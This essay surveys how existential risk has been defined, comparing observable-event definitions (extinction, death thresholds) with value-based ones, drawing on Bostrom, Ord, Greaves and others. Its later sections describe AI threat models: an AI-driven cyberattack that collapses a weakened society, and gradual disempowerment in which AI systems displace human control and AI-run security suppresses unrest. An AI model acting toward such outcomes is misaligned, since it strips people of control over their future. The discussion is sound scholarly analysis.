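# Defining existential risk by observable events or by lost value

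## What "existential risk" means and why its definition is disputed

An existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe that would end humanity or ruin its whole future. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid strikes and advanced artificial intelligence. Philosophers, forecasters and legislators all use the term, but not always with the same meaning. Some mean only human extinction, while others also include futures in which people survive, perhaps for a very long time, but most of what could have been good about the future never comes about.

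The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this sense of the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they threaten (one person, a local group, the whole world) and by whether the victims can recover. A car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. He kept the word "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

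Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why that corner of the chart deserves its own name. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the larger gap between peace and the war with survivors. He saw a much larger gap between the two wars, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the war that kills everyone would prevent all the human history that could take place in that time. As a rough estimate of what would be lost, Bostrom calculates that a billion people alive at a time for a billion years would make 10^18 years of life, or about 10^16 lives of a century each. He treats this as a low estimate because it leaves out any settlement of space.

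On this reasoning, an existential catastrophe is so bad mostly because of the future that is lost, and only in small part because of the immediate deaths. This makes existential risk hard to define, since nobody can count a lost future the way they can count deaths.

### Risk, catastrophe and extinction

An existential risk is a chance that an existential catastrophe will happen. Before the first atomic bomb went off in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, the first that humans made, because people at the time had reason to give the disaster some probability. So there was an existential risk in 1945 even though the catastrophe people feared could not have happened.

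Even specialists can confuse an existential risk with the catastrophe itself. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (2020), an essay by Michael Aird, cites a published model that gives each pandemic of a certain kind a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this makes little sense, since any global pandemic carries at least a tiny risk of extinction. The modellers presumably meant the chance of causing extinction.

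Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives the case of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. Humanity survives, but most people who worry about existential risk would still want to count this as an existential catastrophe. Some extinctions, however, do not qualify. The heat death of the universe will end humanity if nothing else does first, but a species that lasted until then would hardly have suffered a catastrophe in the relevant sense. Bostrom calls such an ending an existential success, provided that humanity has first realised a reasonably large part of its potential.

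A global catastrophe is very great worldwide harm from which humanity may recover. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), set no sharp threshold. They counted an influenza pandemic with 10 million deaths, excluded an earthquake with 10,000, and left the range in between vague. A pandemic of that size would not be an existential catastrophe if the world then recovered. Aird, in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), points out that an existential catastrophe need not be a global one. If the world settled permanently into a single fundamentalist religion, with most people in favour, deaths might not rise and there might be no economic damage. This could still be an existential catastrophe, though the people living in that world might never notice it.

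### The standard definitions, word by word

In 2002 Bostrom called a risk existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later paper, posted in 2012 and published in *Global Policy* in 2013, revised the definition to a risk that threatens the "premature extinction" of that life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves regards the 2013 and 2020 definitions as essentially equivalent, on the grounds that Ord omits extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential, and uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like "Earth-originating intelligent life".

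Some of these words are factual. Once it is clear who belongs to "Earth-originating intelligent life", an observer could check whether any of it is left. "Premature" is also factual as Bostrom uses it. He means before technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly attain. "Permanent" is factual too, but it is hard to apply because whether a collapse is permanent depends on everything that happens afterwards.

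"Desirable" is plainly evaluative. "Potential" is evaluative too, though less obviously. Humanity's future could hold a great deal of misery, and nobody would regret losing that possibility, so in the definition the word has to mean potential for something good. That leaves open whose standard of good applies and how the good is added up. Ord says outright that he is choosing not to define how the set of possible futures determines our potential. "Drastically" also depends on a value judgment, because a census could measure a 90 percent fall in population, but nobody can measure a 90 percent fall in potential without first deciding what the various possible futures are worth. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, and asks only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains".

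Even "extinction" has not always been free of value judgement. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that if it really were better not to exist, a humanity that chose to die out should not count as an existential disaster. He said his definition of the extinction scenarios implicitly assumed that being alive is no worse than not existing. By the 2013 paper, he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that some theories of value would judge fairly benign, and he denied that being bad all things considered is part of the definition. This changed what the extinction half of the definition requires, though the change is not apparent from the two official wordings alone.

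### Bostrom's four classes

The same mixture of fact and value runs through the classification in the 2013 paper, where Bostrom divides existential risks by the outcome they threaten:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets to technological maturity. Civilisation might collapse and not recover, or level off somewhere above today's technology, or go through collapse and recovery again and again.
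- Flawed realization: humanity does reach technological maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which machines replace biological people and turn out to lack consciousness, so that there is enormous wealth and arguably nobody there to enjoy it.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments wreck them for good. Bostrom thinks the main danger here might be an encounter with intelligent adversaries from outside, such as extraterrestrials.

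(In 2002 he had used a slightly different set of four, with the catchier names of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers.)

Bostrom writes that extinction and stagnation have "purely descriptive criteria", while flawed realization and subsequent ruination rest on a value judgement. "Dismally", for instance, means that only a small part of the achievable value is ever realized. Two people could agree on every physical detail of the world of unconscious machines and still disagree about whether a catastrophe had taken place.

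He does not think this makes the concept useless, and he compares it with "democracy". Anyone can see, without making a normative judgement, that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, yet there may be other cases that nobody can classify without taking a stand on some normative question. The comparison seems fair up to a point, but students of democracy have plenty of uncontested examples to calibrate on. Nobody has seen an existential catastrophe, so people who disagree about the hard cases have no record of easy ones to compare them with.

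### Events, value and probability

An empirical definition, which philosophers also call "descriptive", uses only facts that an observer could in principle check, with no judgement of good or bad. "The premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" is one example, and "the death of at least 95 percent of all people within five years" would be another. A value-based definition, which philosophers call "evaluative", refers to how good or bad the future is or could be. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), for example, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

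Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose, to keep it simple, that humanity has just two possible futures: a flourishing one worth 100 units and a ruined one worth 0. If the flourishing future has a probability of 80 percent, the expected value is

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

Now suppose that a dictatorship takes over the entire world, with surveillance so thorough that humanity has a 1 percent chance of ever getting free and flourishing after all. The sum becomes

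0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1.

The takeover has removed 79 of the 80 units, about 99 percent, possibly without killing anyone, in which case a definition that counts deaths would miss it. But someone had to choose the figures 100 and 0, and no one could have derived them by observing the dictatorship.

The example also shows the difference between judging ex ante (by the probabilities beforehand) and ex post (by what in fact happened). Suppose the 1 percent chance is realized and the regime falls after three years. The takeover was about as bad as extinction ex ante, but ex post it amounted to three terrible years. Greaves notes that if the label depends on what eventually happens, people living just after such a takeover cannot be certain whether they have been through an existential catastrophe, however permanent the regime looks. They can still speak of existential *risk*, which is a matter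 of probability on either reading. For extinction, the two judgments practically coincide because there is no realistic prospect of recovery, which is a large part of why extinction is an appealing place to draw the line.

The definition matters even if everyone agrees that the outcomes in question are dreadful, because Bostrom also proposes a rule of thumb that depends on it. The rule, which he calls maxipok, is meant for people who want to help humanity as a whole. It is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The definition therefore determines whether people following the rule should put great effort into preventing a flawed future or count it as an OK outcome.

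The definition also matters for estimates of the risk. In the same paper, Bostrom writes that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century are fairly typical. In a note, he supports this with an informal poll of experts, which had a median of 19 percent, and an assumption from the British government's Stern Review on climate economics that works out at 9.5 percent over a hundred years. Both figures are for *extinction*. If the total should also include three further classes of catastrophe, it ought to be higher, unless those classes add almost nothing.

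### The question on the Effective Altruism Forum

On 29 November 2021, Linch Zhang posted *How would you define "existential risk?"* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Zhang called the standard definition, which Bostrom gave in 2002, "poetic" but "more than a bit vague", and asked for alternatives that were precise, clear and unambiguous.

Aird answered that an existential catastrophe destroys the vast majority of humanity's potential, and that the exact fraction did not matter much. He was more concerned about what "potential" is. As Aird reads it, Ord's definition in effect refers to whatever moral theories one finds credible. If that is right, two people with different ethics can use the same definition but disagree about which outcomes count as existential catastrophes.

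Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, thought that anyone who wants precision should stop using the category "existential risk." He said it imposes a yes-or-no division on something that comes in degrees, and that people should care about the loss of expected value.

On 1 December, William Kiely argued that people should instead define existential risk by value, with an admittedly arbitrary threshold set far below the best possible future. He cited Linch Zhang's point that defining it entirely empirically is "kind of impossible". Kiely is the source for Zhang's remark, and he does not give Zhang's reasons for it.

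Taken literally, Zhang's remark is too strong, because a wholly empirical definition is possible. Greaves classes the definition of existential risk as the risk of premature extinction as purely descriptive. But she objects that it is too narrow to cover the cases people worry about, and she knows of no existing definition that covers them and stays purely descriptive. Zhang presumably had the wider concept in mind, and he may well be right about it.

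This leaves three positions. The first is to define existential catastrophe by events, which makes the term narrower but lets people check whether it applies. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord, despite their 2015 proposal, have both suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have some advantages. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp say that ambiguous definitions often mask moral assumptions, and they want researchers to study catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of human existence. The second position is to define existential catastrophe by value, as Kiely wants to, and accept the arguments about ethics that come with it. The third is to drop the category and talk about expected value directly, as Stein-Perlman proposes. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a Forum essay from October 2022, also supports this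 position. It argues that the standard vocabulary steers people away from expected-value analysis, and its author has stopped using the standard terms.

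## The case for defining existential risk by observable events

The simplest precise definition of "existential risk" is the risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss this "simple definition" in their 2015 paper before proposing their own, which uses expected value. Under the simple definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that "causes the end of existence of our descendants". They like that it marks a natural division and is easy to understand. They doubt that it covers everything, but still advise people to say "extinction risk" instead of "existential risk" wherever the narrower term will do. "Existential risk" is jargon for something people can often discuss using the familiar idea of extinction, since all the definitions in the paper give the same answer much of the time.

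Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, shows why it seems natural to separate extinction from catastrophes that people survive. A species is either extinct or not, while survivable catastrophes range in severity from the barely noticeable upward, so anyone who draws a line among them has to choose where to put it. Torres had earlier suggested keeping the term "existential risk" for extinction alone, but in this essay decided to include the worst survivable catastrophes too.

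Even the simple definition needs care. Greaves notes that it would be no cause for concern in itself if *Homo sapiens* evolved into a different species, or if the Earth became uninhabitable after people had settled comfortably elsewhere. But our own extinction should still count even if an unrelated alien civilisation survived. She settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

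Greaves picks out intelligence and sentience because she thinks they make humans special among the species on Earth, but whether a being has them is still a question of fact, though it may be hard to answer. In Bostrom's example of a world where machines have replaced people, an observer would need to know whether the machines felt anything to tell whether extinction, in this sense, had occurred.

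### Deaths, survivors and money

Researchers have also proposed observable thresholds less severe than extinction. They intended most of these for global catastrophes, but a definition of existential catastrophe could use the same kind of threshold with more extreme figures.

The most common kind of threshold is the share of humanity killed. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, set theirs at about a tenth of the world's population. The wording quoted by Gizmodo also includes events that would "have a comparable impact", which makes the threshold less strict. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, describe a stricter 2022 proposal by Luke Kemp and colleagues. It requires the deaths of at least 25 percent of people and severe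 disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. Kemp and colleagues wanted a figure high enough to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those humanity has already experienced. They kept the 10 percent threshold for what they call "global decimation".

A threshold set as a share of the population scales with the size of humanity at the time. A tenth of the present population is about 800 million people, 80 times the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković gave as a clear case in 2008. Far fewer past events meet the 10 percent threshold. Bostrom and Ćirković listed many past global catastrophes, including both world wars, the Taiping Rebellion and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. At 10 percent, Sundaram and Mani can name only the Black Death and a much-contested fall in population after the eruption of Mount Toba in the Late Pleistocene. The 1918 influenza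 pandemic killed at most 5.4 percent of humanity.

A definition of this kind also needs a time limit. Without one, ageing would count as an existential risk, since it will kill nearly everyone now alive. Torres deals with the same problem by distinguishing how many people an event affects at one moment from how many it affects over time. Ageing kills every member of a generation, but the human lineage continues.

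Some forecasting questions instead set a floor under the number of survivors. A definition might apply, for example, once fewer than 5,000 people were alive. The floor would represent the point at which extinction had become very likely. Sundaram and Mani describe a scenario by Tonn and Stiefel (2013) that shows why a floor might be useful. A trigger such as the destruction of the world's oil resources leads to mass starvation and pandemics, civilisation loses its technology, and the survivors split into enclaves. In the last phase, the few who remain cannot adapt, and natural disasters kill them. A floor is meant to mark the start of that phase. It can differ greatly from a threshold based on the share of people killed, because a catastrophe that killed 99 percent of people today would still leave about 80 million, far above the floor of 5,000.

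Bostrom and Ćirković also judge global catastrophes by economic damage, counting a loss of 10 trillion dollars but not one of 10 billion. They wanted the term to cover serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, and a measure in dollars can include harm that a death toll would miss, such as an economic collapse in which few people die. This measure seems less useful for existential catastrophe, where there might be no economy left in which to price the damage.

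The book's editors set no precise cut-off, but Baum's (2009) review in *Risk Analysis* reported that they define global catastrophes as events causing at least roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damages. Sundaram and Mani call this the most widely used definition in the field, although they find the figures relatively arbitrary. Researchers apparently wanted a numerical threshold enough to treat the editors' illustrative figures as one.

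Some definitions include observable catastrophes other than extinction. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a definition in 2015 that includes catastrophes which kill a large part of humanity and leave the survivors without the means to rebuild society to current living standards. Sundaram and Mani settle on "extinction of humanity or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". An observer could check living standards without judging what the future was worth. But neither definition covers a rich and stable tyranny, so Greaves's complaint that the extinction definition is too narrow applies to them too.

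### Agreeing on what happened

If existential risk is defined by an event, two people can agree that the event has happened even if they disagree about how good or bad it is. Value-based definitions make agreement harder. Greaves leans towards one that uses the probabilities supported by an evaluator's evidence, and she accepts that whether an event counts will then depend on who is evaluating it. Two careful people with different evidence could therefore disagree about whether an event counts without either being mistaken, whereas if they disagreed about a death toll, at least one would be wrong.

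They may still disagree about the facts. A HuffPost article says the Black Death may have killed nearly one in six people on Earth, whereas Sundaram and Mani cite estimates of more than half the world's population, which sounds more like a figure for Europe. The Black Death falls below a 25 percent threshold on the first estimate and above it on the second. If the second were right, the threshold would not serve the purpose Kemp and colleagues chose it for. But better historical evidence could settle this disagreement.

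Although nobody would be around to confirm an extinction, a shared definition helps beforehand by letting people who estimate a probability know that they are all estimating the same thing. Sundaram and Mani contrast Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 risk from volcanoes this century with one from Cassidy and Mani (2022) that goes as high as 1 in 6. Ord's figure is for an existential catastrophe, while the other is for an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation, so both could be right. Much of the gap could come from the difference between these two outcomes rather than from a disagreement about volcanoes.

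### Opposed values and scientific settings

Greaves gives two reasons why someone might see the advantages in a purely descriptive definition that Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her in correspondence. She is not convinced that either reason ultimately favours such a definition.

One argument for defining existential risk by observable events is that people with different values can then agree on which events count. Suppose Ann thinks a world is better the more total welfare it contains, so early human extinction would be an immense loss. Ben thinks humans do so much harm to other animals that their early extinction would be good on balance. (Greaves cites real defenders of both positions.) Imagine a virus that would kill everyone. If "existential catastrophe" means premature extinction, Ann and Ben agree that the virus would cause one but disagree about how bad that would be. If it means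 an enormous loss of value, they agree that an existential catastrophe would be terrible but disagree about whether the virus would cause one. Greaves replies that neither definition clearly makes for a more useful discussion.

That seems fair if Ann and Ben only want to talk about ethics. But when they turn to probabilities, the descriptive arrangement lets them use each other's estimates of the chance that the virus kills everyone, an advantage her reply does not address. With the value-based term, Ben could accept everything the virologists tell him and still honestly report that the virus poses no existential risk. Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of extinction from the ethics of extinction for a similar reason. The descriptive arrangement does leave Ben calling something he would welcome a "catastrophe", which is another point in favour of saying "extinction risk".

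The other reason is that some settings, especially scientific ones, discourage openly evaluative language, so a definition without it might make existential risk easier to discuss there. Greaves replies that the concept can stay evaluative while the scientific work avoids such language. Philosophers and others would decide which possible events seem most likely to be existential catastrophes, and their discussion would motivate separate studies of those events in less evaluative terms. Her example is a scenario in which artificial intelligence helps to lock in some state of the world.

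Her division of labour should work for a study of one scenario. A climate scientist can model crop failure after a nuclear war without any view on what an existential catastrophe is. It works less well for someone estimating total existential risk, because the total depends on which outcomes are included. Sundaram and Mani faced a similar problem when they had to define the subject of their review for the two international bodies. They chose a definition without value words, though they do not say that this problem was their reason.

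### What ordinary risk research can study

Researchers can often study physical events by familiar methods. Bostrom and Ćirković use asteroids as an example. Craters record past impacts, and astronomers can observe the asteroids that are not on course to hit the Earth. If good, long records showed an average of one impact per thousand years, with no trend or cycle, scientists could reasonably put the chance of an impact in the next year at about 0.1 percent. There is no comparable record of how often civilisations lose most of their potential value.

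But an event can be easy to recognise and still hard to predict. Bostrom and Ćirković say that no rigorous method gives the probability of a serious biological terrorist attack within ten years, or of a global totalitarian regime before the end of the century. An observer could recognise either if it happened. They warn that it would be "misplaced scientism" to study only the risks that suit rigorous methods, because this would leave out many of the largest. They accept, however, that researchers may consider where they are likely to make progress when choosing what to study.

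If catastrophes are too rare to count, researchers can study how one would unfold. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides each scenario into three parts: a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit it. With a large asteroid, for example, people lack the technology to deflect it, and dust from the impact spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight long enough to ruin the global food supply. Researchers can describe each of these steps without judging the value of the future.

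Dividing scenarios this way can change what looks worth doing. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and lead to mass starvation. Someone who studies the three dangers separately might think about deflecting asteroids and dismantling warheads, but looking at the food system draws attention to ways of producing food without much sunlight, which could help in all three cases. The framework can also split up what looks like a single danger. Avin and colleagues distinguish a pandemic that begins because governments spent too little on monitoring animal disease from one that begins with a laboratory accident, since the two call for different policies.

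Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object that research on existential risk often concentrates on single, dramatic causes. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The hazard is the outside source of danger, the vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and the exposure is where the two meet. An earthquake is dangerous if buildings cannot withstand it and people have put those buildings in an earthquake zone. The formula multiplies these three quantities only schematically, since it gives no units for them, but it shows that people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard.

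Liu and colleagues then sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with being human, such as our need for constant food and air. Others remain because people do nothing about them, as when they build no defence against asteroids. Careless action creates more. If farmers everywhere grow the same few staple crops, one engineered disease could threaten food across the world. Some vulnerabilities are deliberate, as when a country keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning and accepts a greater chance of accidental war in return for stronger deterrence. The "boring apocalypses" of the title are collapses in which these kinds of weaknesses build up and interact slowly, perhaps without any spectacular hazard.

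Neither framework settles what an existential catastrophe is. Liu and colleagues say they are not necessarily averse to Bostrom's account of the outcome to avoid. They object that researchers have explored too narrow a range of paths to it. Avin and colleagues study how severe global catastrophes might come about. People who define existential catastrophe by lost value could use both frameworks just as well. Even a definition based on systems can easily include a value judgement. Sundaram and Mani give the example of Baum and Handoh (2014), who define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and causes a significant "undesirable" change of state.

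### Choosing an observable stand-in

Greaves discusses two reasons from the correspondence for preferring more descriptive language, but she thinks a third is better. Someone can start with a value-based definition, ask which real events are most likely to meet it, and then write a narrower definition that describes those events in factual terms. The narrower definition focuses attention on the cases that matter most in practice.

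She illustrates this with a case that she admits is unrealistic. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If there were enough victims, the loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from human extinction, so a definition based purely on expected value would count this as an existential catastrophe. The real-world cases that worry people are ones that make the future permanently worse. Someone who wants the term to focus on those cases can require permanence, which is a factual condition and excludes the sadist's case.

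A person's values still help determine which events the definition covers, even if it contains no value words. So do their factual beliefs about which outcomes are likely. Greaves notes that someone with different values or factual beliefs may think the descriptive version departs further from the original. A definition limited to extinction leaves out very little of the danger if nearly all of it comes from extinction, but much more if a permanent dictatorship is about as likely and about as bad.

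## Why observable events do not capture every existential catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt and Ord sought a better definition than the simple extinction one because of a case they call Example A. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible, and lasts for thousands of years. Then a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming stops for decades, and everyone dies. Under the simple definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. They would rather say the catastrophe was the takeover, because it did the worst of the damage and extinction was only a matter of time afterward.

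The extinction definition does apply in Example A, but to the eventual extinction, thousands of years after the takeover that should count as the catastrophe. A defender could reply that the takeover still matters under this definition because it makes extinction more likely. But suppose the regime is so stable that people live under it for as long as a free civilisation would have lasted. Then the takeover has not brought extinction any closer, and the outcome is arguably worse than in Example A because more people live under the regime.

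### Catastrophes that people survive

Besides permanent dictatorship and a nuclear war without recovery, Greaves gives a case in which climate change permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction happen sooner. Suppose the Earth could have supported 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, but can now support only 1 billion. If each life lasts a century, the number of future lives falls from 10^17 to 10^16. The total would be the same if 10 billion people at a time lived on for 100 million years and then died out. So anyone who thinks early extinction is terrible because it prevents so many future lives should be about as worried by the smaller population. This holds even if the population shrank through lower birth rates and nobody died early.

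Greaves points out that even people who do not think extinction is especially bad are likely to regard some of these other outcomes, such as a totalitarian takeover, as existential catastrophes. For them, the extinction definition omits outcomes they fear, in addition to including one they do not consider especially bad.

An observable definition can include these outcomes alongside extinction, but each addition needs a word like "irreversible" or "permanent", and such words are hard to apply. Sundaram and Mani's "irreversible collapse of society worldwide" already covers the nuclear war, and a clause about how many people the Earth can support would be easy to write.

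### Knowing that it will last

Greaves points out that just after a dictatorship takes over the world, nobody can be certain that it will last. After 500 years, people would have much better evidence that it will go on, but no number of years could prove that the regime was permanent, because a revolution could still end it.

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, suggests that "permanent" may also be too strong. A disaster that crippled civilisation for a billion years would not count as existential if civilisation then recovered, because the damage would not be permanent.

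A fixed period would deal with both complaints. For example, a definition might require that a single unelected government rule the whole world for a thousand years. An observer could then reach a definite verdict, but only after a thousand years, and the figure would be arbitrary. It seems better to look for facts about the regime that make recovery unlikely, such as whether it has any rivals left and how much of the population it can watch. An observer could check those facts in the first week, but would still have to judge how likely recovery is, because nobody can observe a probability directly.

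People who define existential catastrophe by the value that humanity in fact loses also have to wait and see how long the regime lasts, so this difficulty has nothing to do with value judgements. Using probabilities would help, and doing so requires no value words. For instance, an existential catastrophe could be defined as an event after which advanced civilisation has less than a 1 percent chance of ever returning.

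### Harm outside the event

The harm that happens during a disaster is the easiest to measure. An odd case about crossing a road leads Greaves to consider whether it is the only harm that should count.

Suppose you help someone cross a road. This slightly changes what other people do, and so which people are eventually born. A century later, through a chain of causes nobody could have predicted, this leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. If an existential catastrophe is any event that brings about the loss of a large part of the future's value, then helping that person was an existential catastrophe. But it seems more natural to say that a harmless event led to a catastrophe.

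One way to get this result is to require that the harm be part of the event itself. This works fairly well for ordinary disasters. When people talk about the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004, they include the deaths it caused, so the tsunami counts as a catastrophe. Even here the requirement may be too strict. Greaves thinks the educational and economic after-effects of COVID-19 arguably belong in any assessment of how bad the pandemic was.

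The requirement gives the wrong answer in the clearest cases of existential catastrophe. On Bostrom's low estimate, the future could contain 10^16 lives. If everyone died tomorrow, the roughly 8 billion deaths would be less than a millionth of that number. Someone who counted only the harm within the event would also have to say that a war that killed everyone was only about 1 percent worse than a war that killed 99 percent of people. Parfit compared these two wars to expose this mistake.

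Greaves therefore rejects the requirement. She thinks the odd result about the road might be acceptable, since it would not give anyone a reason to stop helping people across. Nobody could have foreseen the takeover, and not helping was just as likely to lead to one. Another option is to count only losses that follow reasonably predictably from an event, but that is already close to judging events ex ante, by their probabilities.

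A defender of observable definitions can reply that a definition only has to name events that reliably lead to the loss, not measure the loss itself. Extinction meets this standard about as well as any event could. A death toll is less reliable because what follows depends on the survivors. If 95 percent of people died, the rest might rebuild within a few centuries, or they might never do so. The same observable event would be an existential catastrophe if they never rebuilt and a global catastrophe if they did.

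### Catastrophes without a decisive event

In *The Precipice*, Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this leaves out an important way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In what she calls accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

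She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake images and propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another slide into war.

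The blackouts in this story are an observable event, but they play much the same role as the supervolcano in Example A. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack. Someone who recorded only the attack and its aftermath would miss the preceding years of damage that made it fatal.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path to existential catastrophe that may not need a triggering event. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because these systems depend on people. Workers earn the money they spend as consumers, and states rely on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, for example, labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century.

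If AI can do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply, that dependence disappears. Companies that keep humans in charge lose out to competitors that do not, and states face similar pressure from other states. Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and uses the money to support everyone else, people no longer go hungry, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. Eventually people can no longer meaningfully control resources or influence what happens.

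In the worst version of this scenario, people struggle to meet their basic needs, which an observer would surely notice. The milder version, "relative disempowerment", is harder to capture with a definition based on observable events. People stay rich and the economy grows quickly, but almost all economic activity comes to serve purposes that have nothing to do with them. Kulveit and colleagues say that this would be an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never fell below today's level. The loss need not happen on any particular day. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, treats the absence of a single defining event brought about by a single agent as a key characteristic of gradual loss of control.

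In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and that their societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects serious conflict along the way because people would notice what was happening, argue about it and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they think a state with AI-run security forces might be able to predict unrest and suppress it early.

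Jedlička may well be right that a quiet slide is unlikely. If so, we would see many visible events, such as strikes and uprisings. But those would be reactions to the loss of human influence, and an observer who recorded all of them would still not know whether the catastrophe had happened. A definition also has to cover unlikely outcomes, because people want to use it to estimate how unlikely those outcomes are.

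A better reply is that an observable definition can describe a condition rather than an event. By a common rule of thumb, a country is in recession after two quarters of falling output, and nobody has to identify the moment when things went wrong. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that could serve a similar purpose, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the proportion of popular culture that humans create. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

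It is hard to know which figures to look for. Kulveit and colleagues say that many of these systems have no outside reference point for how well they serve people. They list the critical thresholds as an open research question, along with how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Kasirzadeh also wants regulators to monitor critical thresholds, but leaves where to set them to other work.

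Imagine two worlds in which AI does all the work and makes nearly all the decisions. People could take back control in the first if they wanted to, but not in the second. The economic figures might be identical, but whether people could take back control is a question of fact that more research could answer. Now suppose everyone in the second world is perfectly content. Whether they have suffered an existential catastrophe depends on how much it matters for people to direct their own future, which measurement can't settle.

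### Nobody left to check

Extinction has the opposite problem, since it is a clear event but leaves no one to observe it. Greaves encounters this problem when she considers defining an existential catastrophe as something that causes a person's estimate of the future's value to drop. Extinction would not meet this definition, because it would kill the person before she could revise her estimate.

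No one would be left to observe human extinction. This matters a great deal to anyone who has to decide whether a forecast came true, and it is one reason someone might prefer a floor of, say, 5,000 survivors. It seems a much less serious objection to the definition itself. The dinosaurs went extinct with no one there to record it, and a visitor from another planet could confirm our extinction. In a discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper, one commenter defended the extinction definition because, whatever its problems, it "does not depend on someone's state of mind". The same can be true of a permanent dictatorship, even if only its inner circle knows that it is permanent.

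### Who counts as humanity

It is hard to say what has to go extinct for an event to count as extinction, and the answer can depend on moral judgments. None of the words in Greaves's definition, "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", is openly evaluative. But she chose them because simpler wordings, such as "the extinction of the human species", give the wrong answer in particular cases, and she uses moral reasons to decide which answers are wrong. For example, she prefers "Earth-originating" to "on Earth" because where people live has no moral importance in itself.

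The "Problem of Good Extinction" is one of two cases from Torres that show how much depends on these judgements. It is the familiar case of humans evolving into another species, which Torres calls *Gedanken experimentus* and imagines as wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are. Greaves's definition already allows for this possibility.

The "Problem of Bad Extinction" is harder for Greaves's definition. Suppose someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The mind makes many copies of itself, which soon become far more intelligent than any human. They kill everyone, then settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. If the copies are sentient, then Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life is doing extremely well, so no existential catastrophe has happened on her definition.

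Torres thinks the copies' takeover is an existential catastrophe. Greaves does not discuss this case, but she says that replacement by beings with the right qualities need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Someone who agreed with her could accept Torres's description of the copies and still deny that their takeover was an existential catastrophe.

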